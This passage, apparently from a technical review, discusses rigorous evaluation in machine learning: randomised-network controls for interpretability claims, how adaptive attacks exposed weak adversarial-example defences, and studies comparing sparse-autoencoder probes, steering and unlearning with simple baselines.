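| Detecting a concept from a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These gaps are small, especially for people who had read the left-hand column as proof that training had found the model's own concepts. But the baseline is not entirely random, because its soft-frozen decoder still has plenty of room to learn. A direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder is also free to learn.

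The stricter baselines did worse on most measures. With the decoder or the encoder fully frozen, the SAE reproduced only about 0.6 of the variation, and the editing score fell from around 0.73 to roughly 0.6. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder latents reached an interpretability score of 0.7. The exception was concept detection, where a fully frozen decoder equalled the trained SAE at 0.70 in one setting. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's size, since a few of its 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance.

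They describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and propose that every new design should beat the frozen baselines by a clear margin.

### Proposals to make the control routine

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that the standard analysis reported brain activity related to the people's emotions. They had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for how many they ran, and some came out positive by chance. The episode helped reform statistics in brain imaging. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the inner workings of AI models needs similar reform, with randomised controls in every report.

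The proposed test is simple. A researcher runs the method on the trained network and gets a score, then runs it on B randomised versions of the network and counts how many, k, score at least as high. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

When none of 20 random networks reaches the trained network's score, p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The method doesn't require retraining the language model, and some versions of the control require only a single run of the network or less.

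Linear probes, which elsewhere serve as the simple alternative to SAEs, did poorly on some of this test. A probe that reads whether a film review is positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model, beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but it was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes trained on versions of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. A third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Much of its success was possible from the embeddings alone, although the last layers of the trained model improved the predictions in a way that random layers could not.

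*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of control a low bar. Suppose a network has two internal parts, A and B, that both copy the input, and it outputs "A or B". Someone who switches off B finds that A is enough to explain the behaviour, and someone who switches off A finds the same for B. Both explanations would pass a comparison with a random network, even though each leaves out one of the two parts.

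The control also matters more for claims about what a model has learned than for uses that only require accurate results. If a company's film reviews are sorted accurately, it doesn't matter to the company whether BERT learned about sentiment or whether random layers would also preserve information about words like "dreadful". But someone who finds a latent for deception and concludes that the model has a concept of deception needs to check whether the same latent appears in a random network, where it would only be detecting the word "lie".

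## Testing a defence with attacks designed for it

Developers of adversarial defences rely on attacks to test their claims, which a random network cannot settle. If an attack finds no adversarial examples, the published result is the same whether the attack was weak or the defence was strong.

The quantity that developers want to know is the classifier's robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = average over test images x with label y of [ min over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + δ) = y} ]

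Here f(x + δ) is the classifier's prediction for the altered image, and 1{…} equals 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. ‖δ‖ usually means the largest change to any pixel value. In the most common test on CIFAR-10, ε is 8/255, about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest. The minimum means that an image counts as correct only if the classifier is right for every permitted change. An attack tries only some of these changes, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack might lower.

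### How a flat gradient hides an error

Suppose an image has a single pixel, x = 0.50, which an attacker can change by at most ε = 0.03. The classifier answers "cat", the correct label, when the score 10(x − 0.48) is positive. The score is 0.2 and its gradient is 10, so the attacker can tell that lowering x will lower the score. At x = 0.47 the score is −0.1 and the answer is wrong.

Suppose a developer defends the classifier by first rounding the pixel to the nearest 0.05. Every value between 0.475 and 0.525 becomes 0.50, so the score stays at 0.2 throughout that range. The gradient at x = 0.50 is therefore zero, and a gradient-based attack starting there never moves. But 0.47 now rounds to 0.45, which gives a score of −0.3 and the same wrong answer as before. Researchers call this gradient masking, because the rounding hides the error from the attack without removing it.

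An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get past it. One way is to guess at random between 0.47 and 0.53, since about one guess in 12 lands below 0.475. Another is to keep the rounding when computing the score but ignore it when computing the gradient, which is then 10 again and points towards 0.47. Guessing rarely works on real images, which have thousands of pixel values, but ignoring the rounding in the gradient often does. Both are simple adaptive attacks, meaning that the attacker designs them after the developers have finalised the defence, knows exactly how it works, and is bound only by the limit on δ.

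### Defensive distillation and the ten detectors

Defensive distillation, which had cut one attack's success rate on handwritten digits to 0.45%, held up for about eight months. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it also stopped Goodfellow's one-step attack, an existing attack that had not been designed with distillation in mind. The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) described an attack designed specifically for distillation.

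Carlini and Wagner first worked out why the original attack had failed. A classifier turns raw scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Developers of distilled networks divide the scores by the temperature (100 in this test) only during training, and the network compensates by learning raw scores about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured their average total size as 482, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. If two classes have scores of 1,000 and 0, the probability of the second is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer stores as zero, and its gradient becomes zero too. Papernot's published attack used the raw scores instead, but it gave a change in the score of a very unlikely class as much weight as a change in the score of the leading class, a flaw that the larger scores made far worse.

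Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack mainly by dividing the scores by 100 again before computing the gradient. This doesn't change which class scores highest, so any adversarial example the attack finds also works on the defended network. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits, changing 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation made networks easier to attack, but they found no sign that it protected them. Later that year, their paper *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reported three new attacks that succeeded every time on both kinds of network.

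Other researchers had meanwhile stopped trying to classify adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker: one who didn't know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how it had been trained but had no access to the trained detector.

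Two of the detectors were networks trained on samples to recognise adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, they caught at least 98% of the examples made by the unaware attacker. To test them against the fully informed attacker, Carlini and Wagner treated the classifier and the detector as one network with an extra class called "adversarial", and ran an ordinary attack on it. The attack succeeded on every image, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

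Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple images. Carlini and Wagner also found that giving an attack the obvious goal often made a detector look much stronger than it was, so even a developer who tried an adaptive attack could easily overestimate the detector.

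### The 2018 review and its warning signs

ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted papers on new defences for its 2018 meeting. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defences that came without a proof and whose developers claimed they withstood an attacker with full access to the network. Seven worked by masking the gradient, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

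The attackers found three kinds of masking. Some defences contained a step with no useful gradient, like the rounding above, and the attackers broke these by replacing that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Others altered the image or the network at random, so each gradient was correct for only one random draw, and the attackers averaged over many draws to get a usable direction. The rest used a long chain of repeated computation that made gradients vanish or explode, and the attackers avoided differentiating through the chain.

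| Defence | What it does | Accuracy in its own paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | As above, trained on adversarial examples | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| Randomisation | Resizes and pads the image by random amounts | 32.8% | 0% |
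| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |

The rows use different image collections and limits, so figures can be compared only within a row. The second row, which combines thermometer encoding with adversarial training, is the most informative. Mądry's version of adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy at the same limit, so adding thermometer encoding lowered accuracy by 17 points instead of raising it by 33. Its developers had trained the network against an attack that their own encoding had weakened, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one. For the randomisation defence, Athalye and colleagues ran an attack over many more random choices, which the defence's developers had considered and dismissed as computationally impossible.

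They also listed five results that should make a reader suspect the measurement:

- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps. The longer attack can take more steps from wherever the short one ends, so if it does worse, it has got stuck.
- An attacker who cannot see inside the network beats one who can. The second attacker could always ignore the extra information, so doing worse means that the information (usually the gradient) is misleading.
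- An attack with no limit on δ still fails on some images. Without a limit, an attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so success must be possible every time. In the one-pixel example, the gradient attack fails even when ε is 1.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. They evidently exist, and the gradient isn't leading to them.
- Raising ε doesn't raise the attack's success rate. All the old changes are still allowed and many new ones have joined them, so a working attack should find more errors.

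None of these checks requires a new attack, and a reader can sometimes apply them to a paper's published numbers. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access to the network and 67% against adversarial examples made for a different network. Accuracy was lower against the attack that used less information, which is the second sign on the list.

Each of these signs proves that an attack is weak, but their absence doesn't prove that it is strong, and Athalye and colleagues said that the list might miss some cases. Researchers began to treat passing the checks as proof that a defence doesn't mask gradients anyway, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complained in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network, and concluded that passing all five checks does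 not rule out masking.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Developers responded to this criticism. Almost none tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by early 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether the better tests had produced better defences. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and reported results for all of them. Their attacks substantially cut the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to that of an undefended network.

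The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which activations survive, so the output jumps and the gradient becomes useless to an attacker, as the defence's developers intended. They reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR10 for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues first gave a standard attack 400 steps instead of 40, but it made no steady progress. They then plotted the model's scores along a line leading away from an image and saw plateaus separated by sudden jumps. Because the gradient reflected only the plateau the image was on, they averaged it over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image to smooth out the jumps and find the overall slope, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

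Another defence added random noise to each image and rejected the image if its scores shifted in an unusual way. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. It could detect standard attacks because they produce images that are either barely misclassified or misclassified with abnormal confidence. Tramèr's team designed an attack to produce images whose scores, averaged over the noise, matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class, and the detector caught none of them.

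These attacks used no new techniques and were simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. Many developers had tested their own defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without changing the attack's objective. Tramèr and colleagues thought that papers like their earlier ones were partly to blame, because those papers described the attack that finally worked but not how it was found. This time they also described their first guesses and failed attempts. All the teams behind the thirteen defences agreed that the new attacks worked, except one that didn't reply.

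Incentives probably matter too. A developer whose attack fails has a publishable defence and little reason to keep trying to break it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 defences from top conferences and journals that adaptive attacks have defeated.

### Attempts to make the testing routine

Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all five papers that broke these defences. A few specialists cannot retest all of the hundreds of defences the field has produced, so researchers looked for ways to help developers catch their own mistakes.

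The first attempt was written advice, published as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Its nine authors came from both sides, including Carlini and Athalye but also Papernot and Mądry. They provided a checklist of common errors, which they planned to keep updating. They warned that it was "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence might satisfy every item, while some of the strongest defences, such as Mądry's, did not.

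AutoAttack tests every defence with the same four attacks, so the developer doesn't choose which to use. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes, the third uses gradients to look for the smallest change that fools the model, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. None of them needs tuning, and the model fails on an image if any of the four succeeds. Combining the results matters because attacks often succeed on different images. If one attack succeeds on images 1 and 2 out of four and another succeeds on images 2 and 3, each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but together they leave 25%.

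RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on every entry. Its rules discourage randomness and steps without useful gradients, since these mostly hamper attacks without making a network more robust. Defences with a proof of robustness are an exception. The maintainers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and they rank entries by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

They have needed the outside attacks. MeanSparse is an extra step that developers can add to a finished network to suppress small variations in its internal activations. RobustBench has results for three networks with and without it:

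| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, leading entry | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR10, fourth entry | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR100, leading entry | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the step appeared to help under AutoAttack. But when the attacker used the 2018 trick of approximating the step while computing the gradient, the network did slightly worse than it had without the step. This is a small-scale example of a method whose measured advantage disappears under a suitable test. The correction has also been slow to spread. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a review of the leaderboard's entries, still names the 75.28% version as the most robust CIFAR10 model.

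Other researchers built tools that examine the attack instead of the defence. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio, Sotgiu and colleagues (2021) proposed six automatic indicators that detect problems such as vanishing gradients while a gradient attack runs. They tried the indicators on more than 15 models and also identified two kinds of failure that earlier evaluators had overlooked.

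Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, went further and planted errors for the attack to find. They took a defended network, kept every layer except the last, and chose a test image x. They sampled many altered images well inside the limit ε and a few exactly on it. Then they trained a new last layer to answer 0 for x and the inner images and 1 for those on the limit, and skipped x if the layer couldn't separate the two groups perfectly. The resulting network has a known adversarial example within ε of x. If the developers' own attack can't find one, its failure on the real defence is very weak evidence that the defence works. Zimmermann's team required the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also tried random guessing on the same network to make sure the test wasn't too easy.

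Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed the test, including those of two defences that nobody had yet broken. The attack used to evaluate the first scored 4%, which led the team to an error in the code that let part of the network keep adjusting itself during the attack. After the team fixed the error and gave the attack more steps, the attack passed the test and cut the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The second defence used a detector, which the attack in its original evaluation had ignored. An attack aimed at both parts of the defence cut its accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

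The two evaluations that passed were faulty too. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the classifier's current answer instead of from the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The planted-error test cannot catch this, because the test network makes no mistakes on the original images. For the other, the team could not make the test hard enough. As all thirteen evaluations were flawed, the result shows that the test catches most bad evaluations, but not how often it would reject a good one. Four of the improved attacks that broke their defences also failed the test. An attack that fails the test may therefore still refute a claim of robustness by breaking the defence, but if it doesn't break the defence, that is not enough to support the claim.

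The test has been useful since, although developers don't run it routinely. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) applied it to a new image defence and found that the original evaluation passed the test on just 60% of images. The defence's randomness made its scores so spiky that gradients were of little help to an attacker, but averaging over the randomness broke the defence. Athalye's team had described both the problem and this way around it six years earlier. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues still found many evaluations unreliable because of unverified attack code, mismatched models and unequal computing budgets. They proposed a benchmark that ranks the attacks themselves.

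### What held up

Adversarial training survived these attacks. Athalye and colleagues attacked Mądry's network and could not refute its developers' claims. Mądry and colleagues had reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR10 in 2017, and RobustBench now gives 44.04%, so years of stronger attacks have lowered the figure by about two points. The difference from distillation is that Mądry's team trained and tested against the strongest attack they could build and carried out every check that later appeared on Athalye's list. The figure they reported was far lower than the one reported for distillation.

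Later versions of adversarial training have raised the record. The best entry from 2019 scores 59.53%, the best from 2020 scores 65.87%, and the best from 2024 scores 73.71%. Progress has slowed, and the leading model needed a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images, compared with only 60,000 real images in the dataset. A copy of the leaderboard from April 2026 has no entries newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists the same model first.

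The other survivors are certified defences, which come with a proof that no permitted change can alter the answer. The best known is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. The classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image and gives the most common answer. A small shift of the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer gets at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no change smaller than

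R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This distance is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

A certificate proves that no attack within a given distance can succeed, so it avoids the problem of weak attacks. It gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. RobustBench includes one network, certified by a different technique, for which these bounds nearly meet. Its developers can prove a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. But that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2022 that certified defences in general had not yet reached the robustness of adversarial training.

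Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, a loss that papers seldom show. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR100, a harder collection with 100 classes. The CIFAR100 gap falls to 14 points when only models of exactly the same design are compared. Someone choosing a classifier has to weigh this definite loss of accuracy against protection from an attacker who may never appear.

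The leading CIFAR10 model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which also projected that accuracy on altered images would level off near 90%. People in a small study did about as well, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer fitted their original labels. Reaching that level by scaling up current techniques would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. So the model, at 74%, has about 16 points left to gain rather than 26, but more computing power alone won't close that gap soon.

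Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, call resistance to small image changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade in *Position* (2025). The description is fair, since a change of 3% per pixel still defeats the best network on a quarter of images, but it omits a real improvement of 30 points in accuracy under attack since 2018. By 2025, several safeguards for language models had also proved weaker than their developers' own evaluations had indicated.

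## Comparing the method with simple alternatives

An adaptive attack can show that a defence adds nothing, but many methods do add something, and anyone choosing between them needs to know whether a new method does more than a simple one. Few people had checked this for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by the end of 2024. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) named three earlier papers in which SAEs had helped with a practical task. Each paper covered a single example, and the baselines varied in rigour. They knew of only two papers reporting that SAEs had not helped.

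### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers usually divide their labelled examples into a training set for fitting each method, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set reserved for the final score. In a fair comparison, they give both methods the same examples and the same amount of each one, put similar effort into tuning both, and make every choice before they look at the test set.

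The last rule is easy to break with SAEs because many are available for any one layer. Suppose a researcher tries 20 SAE probes that are all truly 80% accurate, using a test set of 100 examples. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or four points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average score about 1.87 standard errors too high, at around 87%. A single linear probe with the same true accuracy will score 80% on average, so the SAEs will appear about seven points better even though the methods are equally accurate.

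SAE probes also have less information to work with than probes trained directly on the activation. The SAE computes its latents from the activation, which adds no information and loses some, so it can only help by making the right pattern easier to learn. If a few latents represent the relevant concepts, a probe that uses only those latents is less likely to learn coincidences in the training data. Any advantage is therefore most likely to appear when training data are scarce or misleading.

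### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment of this kind. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious safety goals, SAEs should already make possible something that was hard to do before. They looked for a task that other people cared about, that could be scored objectively, and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful, and labeled requests by what the user wanted, whether or not the model refused.

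The usual tool for this is a dense linear probe, which can put weight on every entry of the activation and can therefore learn coincidences. If the harmful examples in the training set end in a bracket more often than the harmless ones, the probe may learn to detect brackets and then fail on requests from other sources. The team expected a probe on one latent, or a handful, to avoid such mistakes. They thought it might beat the dense probe on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, where the requests are of a different kind from those in the training set, but did not expect it to do so on requests like the training ones.

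The researchers used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They had 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. The OOD requests came from different collections than the training and validation requests, and used different disguises for the disguised requests.

The team scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the OOD set. Probes on a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training set and did almost perfectly on new requests of the same kind, but they did worse than the dense probe on the OOD set. The team had predicted the opposite. It is less clear how much worse they did,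 because the team wrote "distinctly worse" in their summary but reported in the detailed results that five or more latents largely closed the gap.

Smith and colleagues suspected that their comparison was unfair to the SAEs. The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on the chat model's activations on general text, not real conversations, so they might have missed concepts that matter mainly in chat. The team trained new SAEs on chat data and, separately, fine-tuned the existing ones on it. Each approach closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe. Adding the probes' own training requests to the SAEs' training data made no significant difference.

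They then checked whether the SAE was losing information that the task required, by training a dense probe on the SAE's copy of each activation instead of the activation itself:

| Requests | Dense probe on real activations (AUC) | Loss when using the original SAE's copy | Loss when using the chat-trained SAE's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 1.0 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| New requests of the same kind | 1.0 | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
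| OOD set | 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

For familiar requests, the SAE's copy of the activations was nearly as good as the original. On the out-of-distribution set, the AUC fell from 0.999 to about 0.95, so the probe ranked the harmless request above the harmful one in roughly one pair in 20 instead of one in 1,000. The SAE had probably discarded information that matters for unfamiliar requests, which no choice of latents can recover.

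The dense probe scored almost perfectly, so the SAE probes could at best have tied with it. The team had also used SAE latents to clean the data beforehand, which probably helped the dense probe. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless examples, because only the harmless ones included questions. The team removed such differences from the data for all the methods. If they hadn't, the dense probe would presumably have learned them and done worse on the OOD set.

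The result contributed to DeepMind's decision to cut back its SAE research, but the team found it hard to interpret. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly with a few latents. Or the model may have the right concepts and the SAE may have missed them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the team became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this kind of test.

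### Adding SAE probes to a toolkit

A method may do badly on one task simply because the task doesn't suit it. Kantamneni and colleagues, two of whom also took part in the DeepMind experiment, collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The probe's tasks included recognising front-page headlines, grammatical sentences and the names of basketball players. Most of the results are for Gemma 2 9B, but they repeated the main ones on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

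The SAE probe was a linear classifier fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative training examples. The baselines were the same kind of classifier fitted to the raw activations, plus four other standard methods, including nearest neighbours and small neural networks. Ten settings were tried for each baseline.

They then tested whether SAE probes help someone who already has the baselines. On each dataset, they chose the method with the highest validation AUC, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus the SAE probes, and compared the test AUC of the two choices. Suppose the best baseline has a validation AUC of 0.90 and a test AUC of 0.89, and the SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. A researcher with both will choose the SAE probe, which lowers the test AUC from 0.89 to 0.87. Researchers who choose by test score can never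 find a loss like this, because adding an option cannot lower the highest score.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the researchers' rule chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. This was no surprise, since a dense probe has little trouble when data are plentiful. The team then made the task harder in four ways:

- They cut the training data, in steps, to as few as two examples.
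- They made one class much rarer than the other, down to 5% of the examples.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- On eight datasets, they tested the probes on changed inputs, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

With flipped labels or changed inputs, the validation set no longer resembled the test set, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with one linear probe on the raw activations. In the first three conditions, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average at any level of difficulty. On the changed inputs, they often did worse than the linear probe.

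In one of the failures, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". One SAE latent matched the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When the team translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent was not active on the French phrase at all. Someone who had seen only English examples would have mistaken it for a latent that represents living rooms in any language.

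### How a positive result shrank

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines at detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni's team tried to find out why their own results differed. Their probes used only the last token of each text, while Anthropic's used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni's team switched to Anthropic's approach on 60 of their datasets, the share on which the SAE probe beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

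The test behind this apparent success for SAEs did not give both methods the same amount of each example. The SAE probe now used the whole text, while the baseline still used only the last token. Anthropic's baseline had also used the whole text, by taking the highest value of each raw activation entry across the text. This works poorly because a single entry usually has no meaning of its own, so neither does its maximum.

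The team therefore built a baseline that learns where to look. If xₜ is the activation at token t, the probe's score for the text is

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

The baseline uses the learned list v to detect the relevant feature and the learned list q to set how much weight aₜ each token gets, with the weights adding up to 1. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when this baseline was included and the validation set was used to choose between whole-text and last-token versions of both methods. More than half of the apparent wins had come from comparing SAEs with a weak baseline.

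Something similar happened when the team used SAEs to look for faults in datasets. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, and in many of these cases the label was wrong. When three large language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, their verdict differed from the label 25% of the time. In another dataset, a punctuation latent revealed that text written by ChatGPT usually ended with a full stop, while text written by people often ended with a space. The team later made both discoveries with an ordinary linear probe as well, so they were weaker evidence of a special strength of SAEs than they had first seemed.

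SAEs still had some advantages. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single latent was considerably more accurate than the linear probe, which had learned from those labels. Looking up a latent's description on a public website is also easier than running a probe over millions of tokens to see what it responds to. An SAE can also separate several patterns in the data, while a probe finds only the strongest one.

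Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Researchers had developed several of these designs to reconstruct a model's activations more accurately with fewer active latents, so progress on this proxy metric seems to have done little to improve probing.

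### Steering

People hoped SAEs could be used for steering as well as for detecting concepts. Steering means changing a model's activations as it writes so that its output moves towards a chosen concept, as Anthropic's researchers did with the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with a range of other methods at both tasks. It tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each one had a latent that was supposed to match it.

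For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it related to the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A single rating of 0 makes the score 0, so a response that just repeats "bridge" gets no credit. Wu and colleagues chose each method's steering strength separately for each concept, using half of the instructions, and scored the method on the other half.

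| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

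The best steering method was to have another language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put that instruction before the user's request. Difference in means, which just subtracts one average activation from another, also beat the SAE latents. The SAE latents did better than the linear probe, even though the probe had been nearly perfect at detection, so a direction that can be used to detect a concept won't necessarily make the model write about it.

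The AUC of 0.695 understates how well SAEs can detect concepts. That score is for the latent whose published description, written by a language model, named the concept. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled training examples to pick the latent instead, the AUC rose to 0.917, so most of the shortfall came from bad descriptions, as they acknowledged. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 without using the model's internal activations, partly because a language model had written the test texts and tended to use telltale words.

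### Removing knowledge

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small Gemma models forget hazardous biology. The older model answered 44% of the 1,273 multiple-choice test questions correctly, but with four options it would get 25% by guessing. To be confident that the model knew an answer, the researchers kept only the 172 questions that it answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options.

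They looked for latents that were often active on hazardous biology texts and rarely on ordinary ones. Setting such a latent to zero whenever it became active had no effect, so they set it to a negative value instead. In one example, the model still gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.99 when a latent for evolution and natural selection was set to zero. When that latent was set to about −20, the model was equally confident in a wrong answer.

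In their main comparison, Farrell and colleagues applied the sparse autoencoder (SAE) method to the newer model, using 10 to 50 latents at a time. They compared it with RMU, an existing method that fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text while preserving them on ordinary text. The two methods removed similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as geography and US history, but it seemed to do less damage to the model's ability to predict web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the SAE method's side effects were similar or larger overall, and that SAEs or the way people use them would have to change greatly for the method to work.

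After RMU, the older model chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%, so some of its apparent forgetting may be a bias toward answering A. Neither result shows whether SAEs were needed, because Farrell and colleagues left a comparison with simple steering directions to future work.

These four studies are less independent than they look. The studies of harmful requests, the 113 datasets and unlearning share some authors, and all four, including AxBench, relied largely on Gemma Scope. A flaw specific to those SAEs would affect all four studies, although Kantamneni's results on Llama make this less likely. A bias against SAEs is less plausible, since several of the researchers had built Gemma Scope and hoped it would do well.

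### What a strong baseline does and does not show

In the public exchange that followed the DeepMind post, Sam Marks, who had co-written one of the earlier positive SAE papers, argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That idea turned out to be wrong here, but it is about interpretability in general, not SAEs in particular. Marks argued that the experiment did not test whether SAEs find clear concepts or a complete set of them, because even if an SAE did both perfectly, a probe on a few latents might still generalise no better than a dense probe.

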